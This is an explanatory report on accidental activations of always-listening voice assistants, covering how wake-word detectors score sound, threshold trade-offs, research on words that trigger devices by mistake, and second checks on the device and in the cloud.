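# Measuring and limiting unintended activation in always-listening AI assistants

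## What always-listening assistants do and what counts as an unintended activation

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them, for example by setting a timer, playing a song or turning off a lamp. The best-known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. Assistants often run on a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection, which people often call by the assistant's name. The same assistant can also run in a phone, a watch, a car or a pair of glasses. Most assistants start when somebody says a wake word, a fixed word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Many devices also have a button that starts the assistant. A wake word lets people start it without pressing anything, but the microphone has to be on before anyone has asked for anything.

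An always-listening assistant sometimes activates when nobody has called it. It may light up in the middle of a conversation, record a few seconds of audio and send them to a company's servers. Counting these events, or judging whether a safeguard prevents them, requires a basic understanding of how the device handles sound when it works correctly.

### From microphone to storage

When someone in a kitchen says "Alexa, what's the weather today?" while the radio is on, the device's microphone is already running. The device holds the most recent sound in a rolling buffer, a small area of memory in which new audio continuously overwrites old. Fortune (2017) put the buffer's length at about one second. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a figure of a few seconds in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), and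 Google gives the same figure for its own Assistant.

A program on the device, the wake-word detector, continuously checks this audio for the wake word. It has to be small. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took apart the software of an Amazon Echo in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* and found that the detector's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and that wake-word detection used about half of the processor's time. The detector recognises a few preset words and cannot transcribe a conversation. The radio presenter's sentences don't match the wake word, so the device discards them from the buffer.

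When an Echo detects "Alexa", its light ring comes on, and it begins encoding audio and notifies Amazon's servers that a stream is coming and where in it the wake word occurs. Schönherr and colleagues observed this after gaining full control of an Echo and decrypting its traffic. The upload also includes audio from before the wake word, about half a second in their tests. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives "a fraction of a second", while Google allows for a few seconds to catch the whole request. Even an intended activation therefore sends some of what was said or heard just before it.

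On the server, a second program usually checks the wake word again, and speech recognition turns the request into text. Other software then extracts what the user wants and the details needed to provide it, which the EDPB calls intentions and slots. Here the intention would be a forecast and the slot would be "today". If an outside developer's app supplies the answer, it receives the intentions and slots but in most cases no recording. The server then composes a sentence, converts it to speech and returns the audio file. It also instructs the speaker to stop sending sound from the microphone. The speaker plays the answer, its light goes out and it returns to standby.

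Assistants usually keep some data after a request. Amazon keeps recordings and transcripts, which the account holder can review and delete or set to delete automatically after 3 or 18 months. If the account holder chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Google does not save the audio by default. An unintended activation sets off the same sequence as a real request unless a later check stops it.

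### Listening, recording and uploading

The phrase "always listening" is confusing because people use it in two senses. McClure (2026), in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*, calls Echo devices technically always listening for the wake word, though not always recording. *How Alexa is listening*, from Washington University in St. Louis, states that such devices "are not always listening". Both descriptions fit a device that processes sound locally and continuously, keeps none of it beyond the buffer, and uploads nothing until the detector finds a match.

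Manufacturers give the same account, and outsiders can test it. Schönherr and colleagues examined an Echo and found that it sent microphone audio to Amazon only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other assistants they studied, except that a Xiaomi speaker appeared to upload sounds that had narrowly failed its local check, with no light showing. The close inspection covered a single Echo running software from October 2019, and a manufacturer can change this behavior with an update.

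Since 28 March 2025, Alexa devices have sent all audio recordings to the cloud for processing, as The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported. This change applies to what people say to Alexa after the wake word. Amazon currently says that, by default, a device still stores and sends nothing until it detects the wake word or somebody presses the button.

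### Unintended activations, false accepts and false rejects

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) define an activation as any time a smart speaker perceives a wake word and listens for a command. They call it a misactivation if the wake word did not trigger it. In other words, an activation is unintended when an assistant starts listening for a request, or responds, though nobody meant to call it. A speaker that lights up and goes dark again has still activated, even if no audio leaves the house.

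In everyday terms, an activation is unintended if nobody meant to wake the assistant. The research definition instead depends on whether the wake word was spoken, because researchers can't tell from a recording what people intended. Dubois and colleagues, for example, played television shows to their speakers and could search the captions for the wake word. The two definitions usually agree, but when a character on screen says "Alexa", the activation is unintended only in the everyday sense.

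Engineers call the detector's own mistakes false accepts and false rejects. A false accept occurs when the detector decides that somebody called the assistant but nobody did, and it is usually measured per hour of audio. A false reject is a genuine call that the detector misses, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine calls missed. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, though a better detector can reduce both. Google, for example, lets owners adjust how sensitive a speaker is to "Hey Google". If a speaker ignores a father whenever he calls over a running tap, his family can raise the sensitivity so that it accepts a blurred "Hey Google", but it may then also accept a blurred "OK, cool" from the living room. Lowering the sensitivity again makes false accepts rarer, but the father has to shout to get a response.

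An assistant can also be right to ignore its wake word. In the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, the captions contained the word "computer" 60 times, but only 12 of those occurrences activated an Echo set to that wake word. Silence was the right response to the other 48 because nobody was addressing the device, although a test of word detection alone would count them as misses. The researchers took the low activation rate as a sign that manufacturers try to keep devices from responding to wake words spoken out of context.

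### Four causes

Unintended activations come about in four main ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The familiar cause of unintended activation is speech that sounds like the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues recorded "a lesson" activating Alexa, "commuter" activating an Echo set to "Computer", and "a city" activating Siri. The risk depends on the household's language. The German "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, resembles "Amazon", and the Mandarin word for "big brother" resembles "Echo". A few triggers were not speech, including a car horn in an episode of *The Simpsons*. These activations are all detector errors, so a more accurate detector would help.

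An activation can be unwanted even when the detector correctly recognizes the wake word, because the speaker may mean something else by it. Schönherr and colleagues counted 62 uses of the word "Amazon" in the newscasts they played, 49 referring to the company and 13 to the wildfires in the rainforest. To avoid such activations, a system needs some evidence about whom the speaker is addressing.

A software fault can start or prolong recording without any misheard word. Dubois and colleagues cite a bug in the Google Home Mini that continuously transmitted audio to Google's servers. The cause of a more recent case is less clear. In October 2026 an owner of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses reported that three separate pairs had captured ordinary conversations without the phrase "Hey Meta". *Some Ray-Ban Meta owners say their glasses are listening without being asked* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that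 recordings and transcripts appeared in the app although the owner had switched off the setting for responding without the phrase. Several other owners described similar activations, but the outlet had not reproduced the behaviour and saw no evidence that it was widespread. Meta replied that the issue "has been resolved" but gave no cause, as TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) pointed out. The trouble reportedly began after a firmware update, which makes a fault the likeliest explanation, although an update that made the detector too lenient would look much the same to the wearer.

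Finally, a third party can activate an assistant on purpose. A television commercial or online video might include the wake word, or a similar sound, to activate speakers in viewers' homes. Although someone intended this activation, it still counts as unintended here because no one with a legitimate reason to use the device meant to activate it. Dubois and colleagues mention this risk but measure only errors under normal operation, not attacks.

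Accidental button presses fall outside these four. Google counts them as unintended activations, reasonably enough, but they tell an auditor nothing about the detector.

### Where studies draw the line

Researchers can disagree about whether the same activation was unintended. Dubois and colleagues count an activation as legitimate if the captions contain the exact wake word, even though the speech came from a television. They count it as a misactivation if a similar phrase caused it, such as "Alexandria" instead of "Alexa" or "Siri" instead of "Hey Siri".

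Schönherr and colleagues define an "accidental trigger" more strictly. They discard cases in which the device responded to a word related to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa" or "computerized" for "Computer", and count the wake word itself separately. Amazon's term, "false wake", is the broadest. Its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* give as examples both the name "Alex" and someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television.

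| What starts an Echo set to "Alexa" | Dubois and colleagues | Schönherr and colleagues | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A lesson", in conversation | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| "Alexander", in a television drama | Counts | Discarded | Counts |
| "Alexa", in a television advert | Legitimate | Tallied separately | Counts |

An evening with one of each kind of event would count as two misactivations, one accidental trigger or three false wakes, depending on the definition used. The procedures add smaller differences. Dubois and colleagues search the captions for 20 seconds on either side of an activation, so they can fail to count a real misfire that happens shortly after someone says the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues replay each suspicious snippet ten times to confirm it, which removes events that never recur. Neither set of rules is wrong, but their totals can't be compared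 directly because they measure different things.

### Capture without activation, and the people in range

All these definitions cover moments when a device wakes, but people mostly mind what happens to their words. The term "unintended capture" is useful for this separate concern. It means that a device processes, sends or keeps speech or images that the user did not mean it to take in, whether or not the device activated.

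The two often coincide, but not always. According to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, a device temporarily stores short recordings when the assistant "nearly activates", if a setting for improving activation is on. Those recordings stay on the device, but they are captured without the assistant waking. The near misses that the Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload were also captures, and more serious ones. A recording of a genuine request can also include a child talking in the background. Amazon's Follow Up Mode, which is on by default with the newer Alexa+ service on compatible devices, lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word, so a missing wake word during that period doesn't show that an activation was unintended.

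Some wearables record conversations throughout the day without a wake word. Counting misactivations is meaningless for these devices because they have no detector that could mistake other speech for a wake word. Evaluators can still ask which speech the device captured, where it was sent, and who had agreed to that.

The answer to the last question differs from person to person. The owner of a home speaker usually chose the device, accepted its terms and holds the account through which recordings can be found and deleted. Other members of the household live with that choice. Schönherr and colleagues note that manufacturers intend friends and visitors to be able to activate a smart speaker, and that a stored voice profile does not stop them. A guest is therefore a user when asking the speaker for a song, but a bystander when talking to a friend nearby. A bystander is a person within range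 of the sensors who neither owns nor operates the device. In a hotel room or a rental car, the person in charge of the device may not be present.

Dubois and colleagues define potential victims as everyone within range of the microphone who expects the smart speaker to transmit only commands that follow a wake word, including people who never accepted its privacy policy. A wearable extends the group to passers-by, who may not know a device is present. In *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026), Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, complained that the consent prompt and indicator light on the company's Bee wearables inform the wearer but not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to an automatic shutoff and to reminders that tell wearers to ask permission.

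## How a wake-word detector decides and why it misfires

A wake-word detector gives sound a numerical score and starts the assistant when the score passes a threshold. "A lesson" can wake an Echo because the detector sometimes scores it above the threshold for "Alexa". Apple's detailed 2017 description of its "Hey Siri" detector is still a good guide to how such a program works, although the hardware has changed since then.

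### From sound to score

The microphone in an iPhone takes 16,000 samples a second, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. Software converts the samples into frames, each describing the sound's energy at different pitches over about 0.01 seconds. It then passes about 20 frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, to a neural network, a program trained on examples to classify patterns.

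The network estimates the probability that the sound belongs to each of about 20 classes. Most of these are pieces of "Hey Siri", because Apple divided each speech sound in the phrase into a beginning, a middle and an end. The rest cover silence and all other speech.

A strong match with one piece means little, since an "s" occurs in thousands of words. The pieces have to come in the right order, so the detector keeps a running total for each of them:

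F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

F(i, t) is the best total for any route through the phrase that has reached piece i by frame t, and q(i, t) measures how well the current sound fits that piece. The speaker has either stayed on piece i since the previous frame or just moved on from the piece before. The terms s and m adjust the total for staying and for moving, and Apple worked them out from how long each piece lasts in recorded speech. The formula keeps whichever route has the higher total. The total for the last piece is the score for the whole phrase, and it peaks just after somebody finishes saying "Hey Siri".

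Because the score is a sum, several good matches can make up for a bad one. This helps explain why "a city" can wake Siri. Apart from the missing "h", it differs from "Hey Siri" mainly in the "t", which many Americans pronounce as a quick tap close to an "r". In a 2018 article on recognizing the owner's voice, Apple gives "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as further examples of phrases that cause false accepts. Both are unsurprising because, for US English, Apple had modeled two pronunciations of "Siri", one with the first vowel of "serious" and one with the first vowel of "Syria".

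The detector also gets a great many chances to be wrong. One score every 0.01 seconds makes 360,000 scores an hour. If one in a million were a mistake, a speaker in a room with constant talk would still misfire about once every three hours. (Neighboring scores overlap heavily, so this is only a rough picture.)

### What newer detectors do differently

The networks in Apple's account, whose sizes are now outdated, typically had five layers of 32, 128 or 192 units each, depending on the memory and power available on the device. On early iPhones with continuous listening, the smallest network ran on a low-power chip, which woke the main processor to repeat the test with a larger network.

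*Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) reviews almost 250 papers on detectors for small devices. Plain networks like Apple's made up 36.6 percent of the designs counted. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the sound and so need fewer stored values, made up 43.9 percent, and transformers, the type behind today's chatbots, made up 12.2 percent. The models can be tiny. BC-ResNet-1 has 9,200 parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and correctly labels 96.9 percent of the clips in a standard Google collection of short spoken words. A model 25 times its size is less than one percentage point more accurate.

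Those percentages come from clips that each contain a single word, so they don't measure how often a detector would misfire during an evening of television. For continuous sound, many newer detectors replace Apple's running totals with a simpler method. They average the network's outputs over a short stretch to smooth out noise, compare the average with a threshold, and then briefly block further detections so that one word doesn't count twice.

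An existing speech-recognition model can also detect a wake phrase without further training, as Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) showed in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*. For continuous sound, their program averages the model's internal description of the last 1.5 seconds every 0.1 seconds and measures how closely the result resembles the average of 40 recordings of the wake phrase. It reports a detection when the similarity reaches a threshold. The part of the model they used in this test has about 20 million parameters and ran on a server processor, so it is far from ready to run all day in a watch.

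Averaging can blur the order of the sounds, which Apple's formula enforces. *CORD-KWS* (2026) addresses this by also training the network to output the wake phrase's sounds in sequence. The part of the network that does this is discarded after training, so it uses no resources when the detector runs.

### Where manufacturers set the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues took apart a first-generation Echo and found the thresholds its detector uses. The detector gives each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1.

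| Score | Normal use | While playing music or in a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.57 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.43 to 0.57 | Near miss | Accept |
| 0.1 to 0.43 | Near miss | Near miss |

After a near miss, the light stays off and the Echo uploads no audio. The lower threshold during a call probably compensates for the sound the Echo itself plays, which makes a caller harder to detect. But it also means the Echo accepts weaker matches when somebody is likely to be talking near it for minutes at a time. An auditor who plays television shows to an idle Echo tests only the higher threshold.

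Apple's iPhone also adjusted its threshold, lowering it for a few seconds after a sound scored slightly too low, so that a user who repeated "Hey Siri" in the same voice would activate Siri. The rule can't distinguish a user's failed attempt from a similar-sounding phrase on the radio, so two such phrases in quick succession are more likely to cause an unintended activation than either alone.

### The trade-off

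Suppose an engineer plays a detector 100 hours of ordinary speech, then 100 genuine wake-word calls, and counts the errors at four thresholds. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | False accepts in 100 hours | FA/h | Genuine calls missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 60 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 | 20% |

On a graph with false accepts per hour along the bottom and missed calls up the side, the four points form a curve that drops steeply from the upper left and then flattens out to the right. Raising the threshold moves the detector up and to the left along the curve. Going from 0.40 to 0.50 removes 40 false accepts and adds only two missed calls, while going from 0.60 to 0.70 removes only five false accepts and adds eleven missed calls.

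The best threshold depends on the household. A family might call its assistant ten times a day and have five hours of talk or television near the speaker. At a threshold of 0.50, it can expect one false accept a day and a missed call every two or three days. At 0.60, false accepts fall to about two every five days, but missed calls rise to almost one a day. If the television runs for twelve hours instead of five, false accepts more than double and missed calls stay the same, so 0.60 looks better.

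A better detector has a curve closer to the corner where both errors are zero. In Apple's tests, the larger network's curve lay below the smaller one's. Improving a later step can also reduce both errors. When Apple switched to a neural network to check for the owner's voice, false accepts fell from two a month to one, and false rejects fell from 9.8 to 5.2 percent.

The false-accept figures are less certain than they look. Apple measured them on 2,800 hours of audio, just under four months of continuous sound, because rare errors take a lot of audio to count. If "a month" here means a month of continuous audio, false accepts fell from about eight to about four over the whole test.

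False rejects are also hard to count, because a phone that fails to wake keeps no record of the wake word it missed. Apple estimated the rate partly from sounds that scored just below the threshold, collected on devices its development staff carried.

In more recent work, Kim and colleagues chose the threshold that missed the fewest calls while keeping false accepts at or below 0.5 an hour on a set of trial recordings. On new recordings, their detector made 0.47 false accepts an hour and missed 4.51 percent of calls. A compressed version made 0.26 an hour and missed 6.72 percent. Compression changed the detector, and each version had its own threshold, so the two results don't show how changing the threshold affects a single detector. The hourly rates come from speech clips joined end to end without pauses, so the recordings were denser than the sound in most homes.

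### Why the same clip triggers once and not again

Almost all conversation scores close to zero, a little scores higher because it somewhat resembles the wake word, and very little passes the threshold. The sounds that pass should more often score just above the threshold than far above it. Schönherr and colleagues likewise thought that accidental triggers were probably sounds close to the threshold. Genuine calls mostly score high, so those the detector misses should tend to score just below the threshold.

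A sound that scores near the threshold can fall above it on one play and below it on the next. The device cuts incoming audio into frames on its own schedule, and a replayed clip never starts at exactly the same point in that schedule, so each frame contains a slightly different slice of the sound. Some background noise also remains, even in a soundproof chamber like the one Schönherr and colleagues used. A clip that scores 0.56, 0.58 and 0.55 on three plays will wake an Echo once, while a clip that scores around 0.80 will wake it every time.

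An auditor who plays a recording only once will miss some triggers. If a clip wakes the speaker on three plays out of ten, on average, one play has a 30 percent chance of revealing the trigger, two plays have a 51 percent chance, and ten have a 97 percent chance. For the same reason, if a clip fails to wake a speaker after a software update, that doesn't prove the update fixed anything.

### Measuring how close a phrase is to the wake word

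Finding a detector's mistakes by playing recordings is slow, so Schönherr and colleagues also worked out which words were likely to trigger it by mistake and tested those. They used a dictionary that transcribes more than 130,000 English words into phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and measured how far each candidate was from the wake word.

Their measure is a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. An edit can substitute one phone for another, delete a phone or insert one. The weighted version gives each type of edit its own cost:

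L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of phones in the wake word. The best-performing weights were s = 1.46 for a substitution, d = 1.30 for a deletion and i = 0.24 for an insertion, so an extra sound matters far less than a missing or wrong one.

There are usually many ways to turn one phrase into another, and the distance uses the cheapest. A computer finds it by building up from shorter pieces. Let C(a, b) be the lowest cost of turning the first a phones of the wake word into the first b phones of the candidate, with C(0, 0) = 0. Then:

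C(a, b) = min{ C(a−1, b) + d, C(a, b−1) + i, C(a−1, b−1) + s }

The three options are to delete a phone, insert one, or pair the two current phones, which costs nothing if they are the same.

"Alexa" has six phones: AH, L, EH, K, S, AH. "A lesson" also has six: AH, L, EH, S, AH, N. The lowest-penalty way to turn the first into the second is to delete the K, for a penalty of 1.30, and insert an N at the end, for 0.24. The other five phones match and add no penalty. The total is 1.54, and dividing by six gives a distance of about 0.26. Comparing the phrases position by position would require three substitutions and give a distance of 0.73.

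Schönherr and colleagues also refined the weights for individual phones because they reasoned that swapping one vowel for another should matter less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. To set these weights, they altered phones in the transcripts of synthetic speech and measured how much worse a speech recognizer's match became.

### How well the distance predicts triggers

To test the method, Schönherr and colleagues had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers and recorded 826 triggers. To exclude triggers that the distance could not plausibly explain, they kept only the 255 that some choice of weights would place among the 500 words closest to the wake word. For each wake word, they tuned the weights on the other wake words and counted how many of its triggers were among the 100 closest words.

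| Wake word | Triggers kept | Found with equal costs | Found with refined costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | 52 | 9 | 24 |
| Computer | 75 | 17 | 32 |
| Echo | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Amazon | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Cortana | 45 | 13 | 10 |
| Hey Cortana | 38 | 9 | 6 |
| OK Google and Hey Google | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This is far better than chance, since a hundred words drawn at random from the 50,000 would contain one of the 52 "Alexa" triggers only about one time in ten. The refined costs helped most with Amazon's wake words and did worse than equal costs for Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, so no single set of costs suits every detector. More than two thirds of the original 826 triggers had dropped out before this test, and a search by phonetic distance would tend to miss them.

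People rarely speak in single words, so Schönherr and colleagues then searched transcripts of dinner parties for sequences of one to three words that sound similar to each wake word. They tested 2,700 candidates and found 132 that triggered an assistant, including "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon".

Tests with synthetic voices may overstate how often these phrases wake a device. Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, asked volunteers to record the 89 phrases on that list that had been mistaken for Amazon's wake words. The usable recordings came from 76 people. Only 150 of the 5,251 clips, just under 3 percent, woke an Echo Dot, though 54 of the 76 people woke it at least once. Speaking speed made no visible difference, but the speakers whose recordings woke the device varied their pitch more, which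 a pronouncing dictionary doesn't capture. Most of the volunteers were not native English speakers, and they recorded isolated phrases on their own equipment, so the 3 percent rate may not carry over to conversation in an American home.

### Which sounds matter

Counting the edits between a word and the wake word gives every sound about equal weight. *LeakyPick* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this approach. In its tests, an Echo Dot reliably reacted to 89 words, 52 of which were three or more edits away from "Alexa" in a simplified phonetic spelling. That spelling drops most vowels and shortens "Alexa" to four letters, so three edits change most of the word.

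In *FakeWake* (2021), Chen and colleagues looked for the sounds that detectors depend on. They built a program that generates words likely to fool a detector and found 965 that worked across eight English and Chinese smart speakers. Plain Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another, did not separate these words from ones that failed, so they fitted a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to find which sounds did. For "Alexa", the "ks" in the middle was one of the decisive sounds.

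Siegert's recordings fit this finding. Nine phrases woke the Echo Dot set to "Alexa", and eight of them, such as "collects", "unlike some" and "select song", have a "k" closely followed by an "s" or "sh". The ninth, "a lesson", has no "k", so that combination isn't essential. The recordings are also weak support because Schönherr and colleagues had picked the phrases for their resemblance to "Alexa".

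How often a detector misfires also depends on the wake word. Amazon reportedly chose "Alexa" partly for its "x", which makes the name unusual. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake words because "Hey Cortana" had fewer triggers than "Cortana". Yet the short word "Echo" had fewer than either, so distance from common speech seems to matter more than length. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) proposes estimating a candidate's distinctiveness before a product exists, by adding up how easily it could be confused with every word in the vocabulary. Two versions of the estimate ranked some candidates differently, and a real detector's errors also depend on its design and training.

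### Testing with words that detectors train on

With a list of generated words, an auditor can find weaknesses quickly and run the same test on every device. The list can't show how often a device misfires in a home, because that depends on how often people there say phrases like "my cereal". Manufacturers can also use the list to train a detector to reject the words on it.

Chen and colleagues did this with their own generated words and reduced false accepts. *CORD-KWS* picks the nearest neighbors of each training word by phone edit distance and trains the network to tell them apart. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (2025) describes a small wearable trained on near-rhymes such as "hey dobby" and on clipped pieces of its wake phrase. Reported gains can be very large. *MALEFA* (2026) reports a false alarm rate below 0.01 percent on a collection of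 recorded meetings, compared with 17.9 percent for an earlier system. Without the part of its training that penalizes false alarms, the rate was 14.5 percent. These are not hourly rates, so they can't be converted into misfires per evening.

Despite such methods, *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper from Samsung's research arm, still calls false wake-ups a persistent challenge. One possible reason is that training on a word's phonetic neighbors does little to prevent activation by triggers that aren't neighbors, like most of the 826 that Schönherr and colleagues recorded. A detector trained this way would also do well on a test that uses the same phonetic distance to pick its words, even if it hadn't improved on anything else. A fair test needs words that the manufacturer hasn't seen, some of them chosen by another method, and long recordings of ordinary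 speech.

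## Second checks on the device and in the cloud

When a wake-word detector accepts a sound, most assistants check it again before they answer. A later check can use a much larger model than the detector because it doesn't have to run all the time. A false accept is a local trigger if a later check rejects it and a confirmed trigger if it passes every check. After a confirmed trigger, the assistant keeps listening or responds.

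Phones benefit most from this arrangement because they run on batteries. In *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices*, Gruenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) calculated that to use less than 1 percent of the battery's charge in a day, constant listening could draw no more than about 1 milliamp. Google's detector therefore ran on a low-power chip that typically had 128 kilobytes of memory. Two seconds of recent audio took up half of that memory, and the detector's model took up 13 kilobytes. Whenever the detector accepted a sound, the phone's main processor ran a larger model, which briefly drew 10 to 100 times as much current. The engineers usually tuned the detector to wake the main processor only a few times an hour, even during constant speech.

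Other designs allow more false accepts at the first stage. *Multi-task Learning with Cross Attention for Keyword Spotting* (2021) describes a detector set to make about 21 false accepts an hour on the test recordings, with a larger model to reject them. A first-stage detector's hourly rate of false accepts is therefore a poor guide to how often the assistant wakes by mistake.

In 2023 Apple described the whole sequence of checks for "Hey Siri" and "Siri". When the detector accepts a sound, a larger model, which Apple calls the checker, scores the clip again. On personal devices such as the iPhone, speaker-recognition software then compares the voice with the owner's. Finally, several programs examine everything the person said, including the request, and can cancel the activation. Recent devices that can transcribe speech themselves do all of this without a server.

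### Scoring the clip again

The detector has to score sound as it arrives, but the checker gets a finished clip, so it can use the end of a phrase to interpret the beginning. The clip usually includes a margin in case the detector is wrong about where the phrase starts or stops. In *Multi-task Learning with Cross Attention for Keyword Spotting*, the clip runs from 0.5 seconds before the phrase to 0.3 seconds after it.

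A larger model can still accept phrases that sound like the wake word. In *Multi-task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, Sigtia, Clark and colleagues (2020) started with a checker for Apple's smart speaker that had about five million parameters and was trained to identify speech sounds in general. It gave high scores to phrases that resembled "Hey Siri". They then trained it on two tasks at once, adding 40,000 recordings that had caused false triggers and 140,000 of the real phrase. At many thresholds, the new checker missed almost half as many genuine calls for the same number of false accepts, without extra parameters.

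Sigtia and colleagues tested the checker with 100 people who gave scripted commands in controlled conditions, some with loud music playing from the speaker itself. They also tested it with 42 employees who used a speaker at home for two weeks. The new checker did better than the old one in both tests, but error rates were generally much higher in the homes. The researchers attributed this to more spontaneous speech, changing background noise and a wider range of voices, including children's. An error rate that a manufacturer measures on scripted recordings may therefore be lower than the rate in homes.

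### Recognizing the owner's voice

Apple lists three ways a phone can wake by mistake: the owner says something like "seriously", somebody else says "Hey Siri", or somebody else says something like "cereal". Speaker recognition can stop the phone from responding to somebody else, but not to the owner saying "seriously".

During setup, the owner reads five phrases aloud, such as "Siri, how's the weather?" A neural network converts the recordings into a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the owner's voice, and the phone stores this list. When somebody later wakes the phone, the network produces another list from that person's voice. The software measures how similar the two lists are and, as with the wake word, accepts the voice if the similarity passes a threshold.

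Apple runs this comparison twice. The first time, the software has only the wake phrase and quickly decides whether to keep listening. The second time, it also has the request, and the longer sample makes the decision more reliable.

Gruenstein and colleagues found that speaker recognition reduced false accepts by a factor of 5 to 10 and added less than one percentage point to the share of genuine calls to the assistant that were missed. Most of the false accepts came from televisions, radios and other people, whose voices the software almost always rejected. The benefit would be smaller for someone who lives alone and spends the day on the phone, because more of the speech near the microphone is the owner's. A shared smart speaker that has to answer guests can't use the check this way.

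### Analyzing the whole utterance

The words after an apparent wake word are often the best evidence of whether the speaker meant to call the assistant. "What time is it?" is probably a request, while "Let's go grab lunch" probably isn't. Apple's devices check this with three programs, each using different evidence.

One check uses the speech recognizer's uncertainty. As a recognizer transcribes speech, it keeps several competing guesses about the words. A clear request usually leaves one strong guess and few alternatives, whereas background noise or half-heard conversation leaves many. The check examines all the guesses because the most likely one can include a "Hey Siri" that nobody said. Recognizers for assistants make this mistake because they learn from recordings full of wake words.

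Another program uses only the sound, including the rhythm and melody of the speech and how far the voice stands out from the background. It doesn't use the transcript, so a "Hey Siri" inserted there can't affect its result.

The third program uses the transcript to judge whether the speaker is addressing an assistant. It also checks whether someone is using "Siri" as an ordinary noun, as in a conversation about the product. Assistants without a wake word have to rely entirely on such judgments.

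In *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation*, Garg, Chang and colleagues (2021) measured how much the extra audio helps. They tested a sound-only program at Apple on 88,000 genuine activations and 2,800 false ones. With one second of audio after the wake phrase, it cancelled 95.8 percent of the false activations at a setting that also cancelled 1 percent of the genuine ones. Another second of audio raised the share of false activations cancelled only slightly, to 96.3 percent.

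Those percentages are of two groups of very different sizes. In the test, the program cancelled about 2,680 false activations and 880 genuine requests. Someone who calls Siri 100 times for every false activation would lose about one genuine request for each false activation avoided, and might prefer not to have the check.

### Verification in the cloud

A server can run larger models than a speaker can, and a company can update them without updating the device. Amazon introduced cloud verification for Alexa in 2017. Under Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, written for manufacturers that build Alexa into their own products, a device must send half a second of sound from before the wake word, the wake word itself, and any speech that follows until the server signals it to stop. The server uses the opening half-second to gauge the background noise. If it can't find the wake word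 in the recording, it discards the utterance.

Checking audio on a server exposes some private conversation, because the server must receive part of it before rejecting it. In the Echo tests by Schönherr and colleagues, that part usually lasted a second or two. A check on the device can reject the conversation without sending any of it, which Garg and colleagues give as a reason for designing a program that needs no server.

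When Schönherr and colleagues ran their tests, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all used cloud verification. The researchers couldn't see the servers' decisions, so they inferred them from the speakers' lights. If a light went out within two seconds, they assumed the server had rejected the trigger. If it stayed on longer, or the assistant replied, they counted the trigger as confirmed. Two people classified the events separately and agreed closely. The same trigger didn't always get the same result, since a server sometimes confirmed one it usually rejected, and vice versa.

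The speaker with Microsoft's Cortana triggered by mistake far more often than the others, but the server rejected nearly all of these triggers. Only 8 of 197 passed. For some other wake words, about half did. The researchers played 13 sets of recordings, each 24 hours long. One set, of dinner parties, added a single Cortana trigger that is not among the 197. The other 12, of television, news and people reading aloud, come to 288 hours:

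197 / 288 = 0.68 false accepts an hour

8 / 288 = 0.03 confirmed triggers an hour

False accepts occurred once every hour and a half, and confirmed triggers once every 36 hours. The researchers played each set twice and counted repeated triggers only once, so the rates are for distinct triggers per hour of material. Playing each set only once would probably have produced somewhat fewer.

Counting only the triggers confirmed by the cloud can reverse a comparison between speakers. An Echo set to "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers in the same 288 hours, or 0.34 an hour, half as many as Cortana. If half of them passed the cloud check, Alexa would have had 0.17 confirmed triggers an hour, about six times as many as Cortana. The confirmed rate matters more to someone worried about an assistant interrupting dinner or recording a long stretch of conversation. But for someone who wants no private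 speech to leave the house, Cortana's rate is still 0.68 an hour, because the speaker had to upload audio before Microsoft's server could reject it.

It is hard to predict which phrases a server will reject. On their project website, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues give examples from television shows. "We like some privacy" activated an Echo with the wake word "Alexa", but the server rejected it. "A letter" passed both the Echo's check and the server's, and "Hey Jerry" passed both of Siri's checks.

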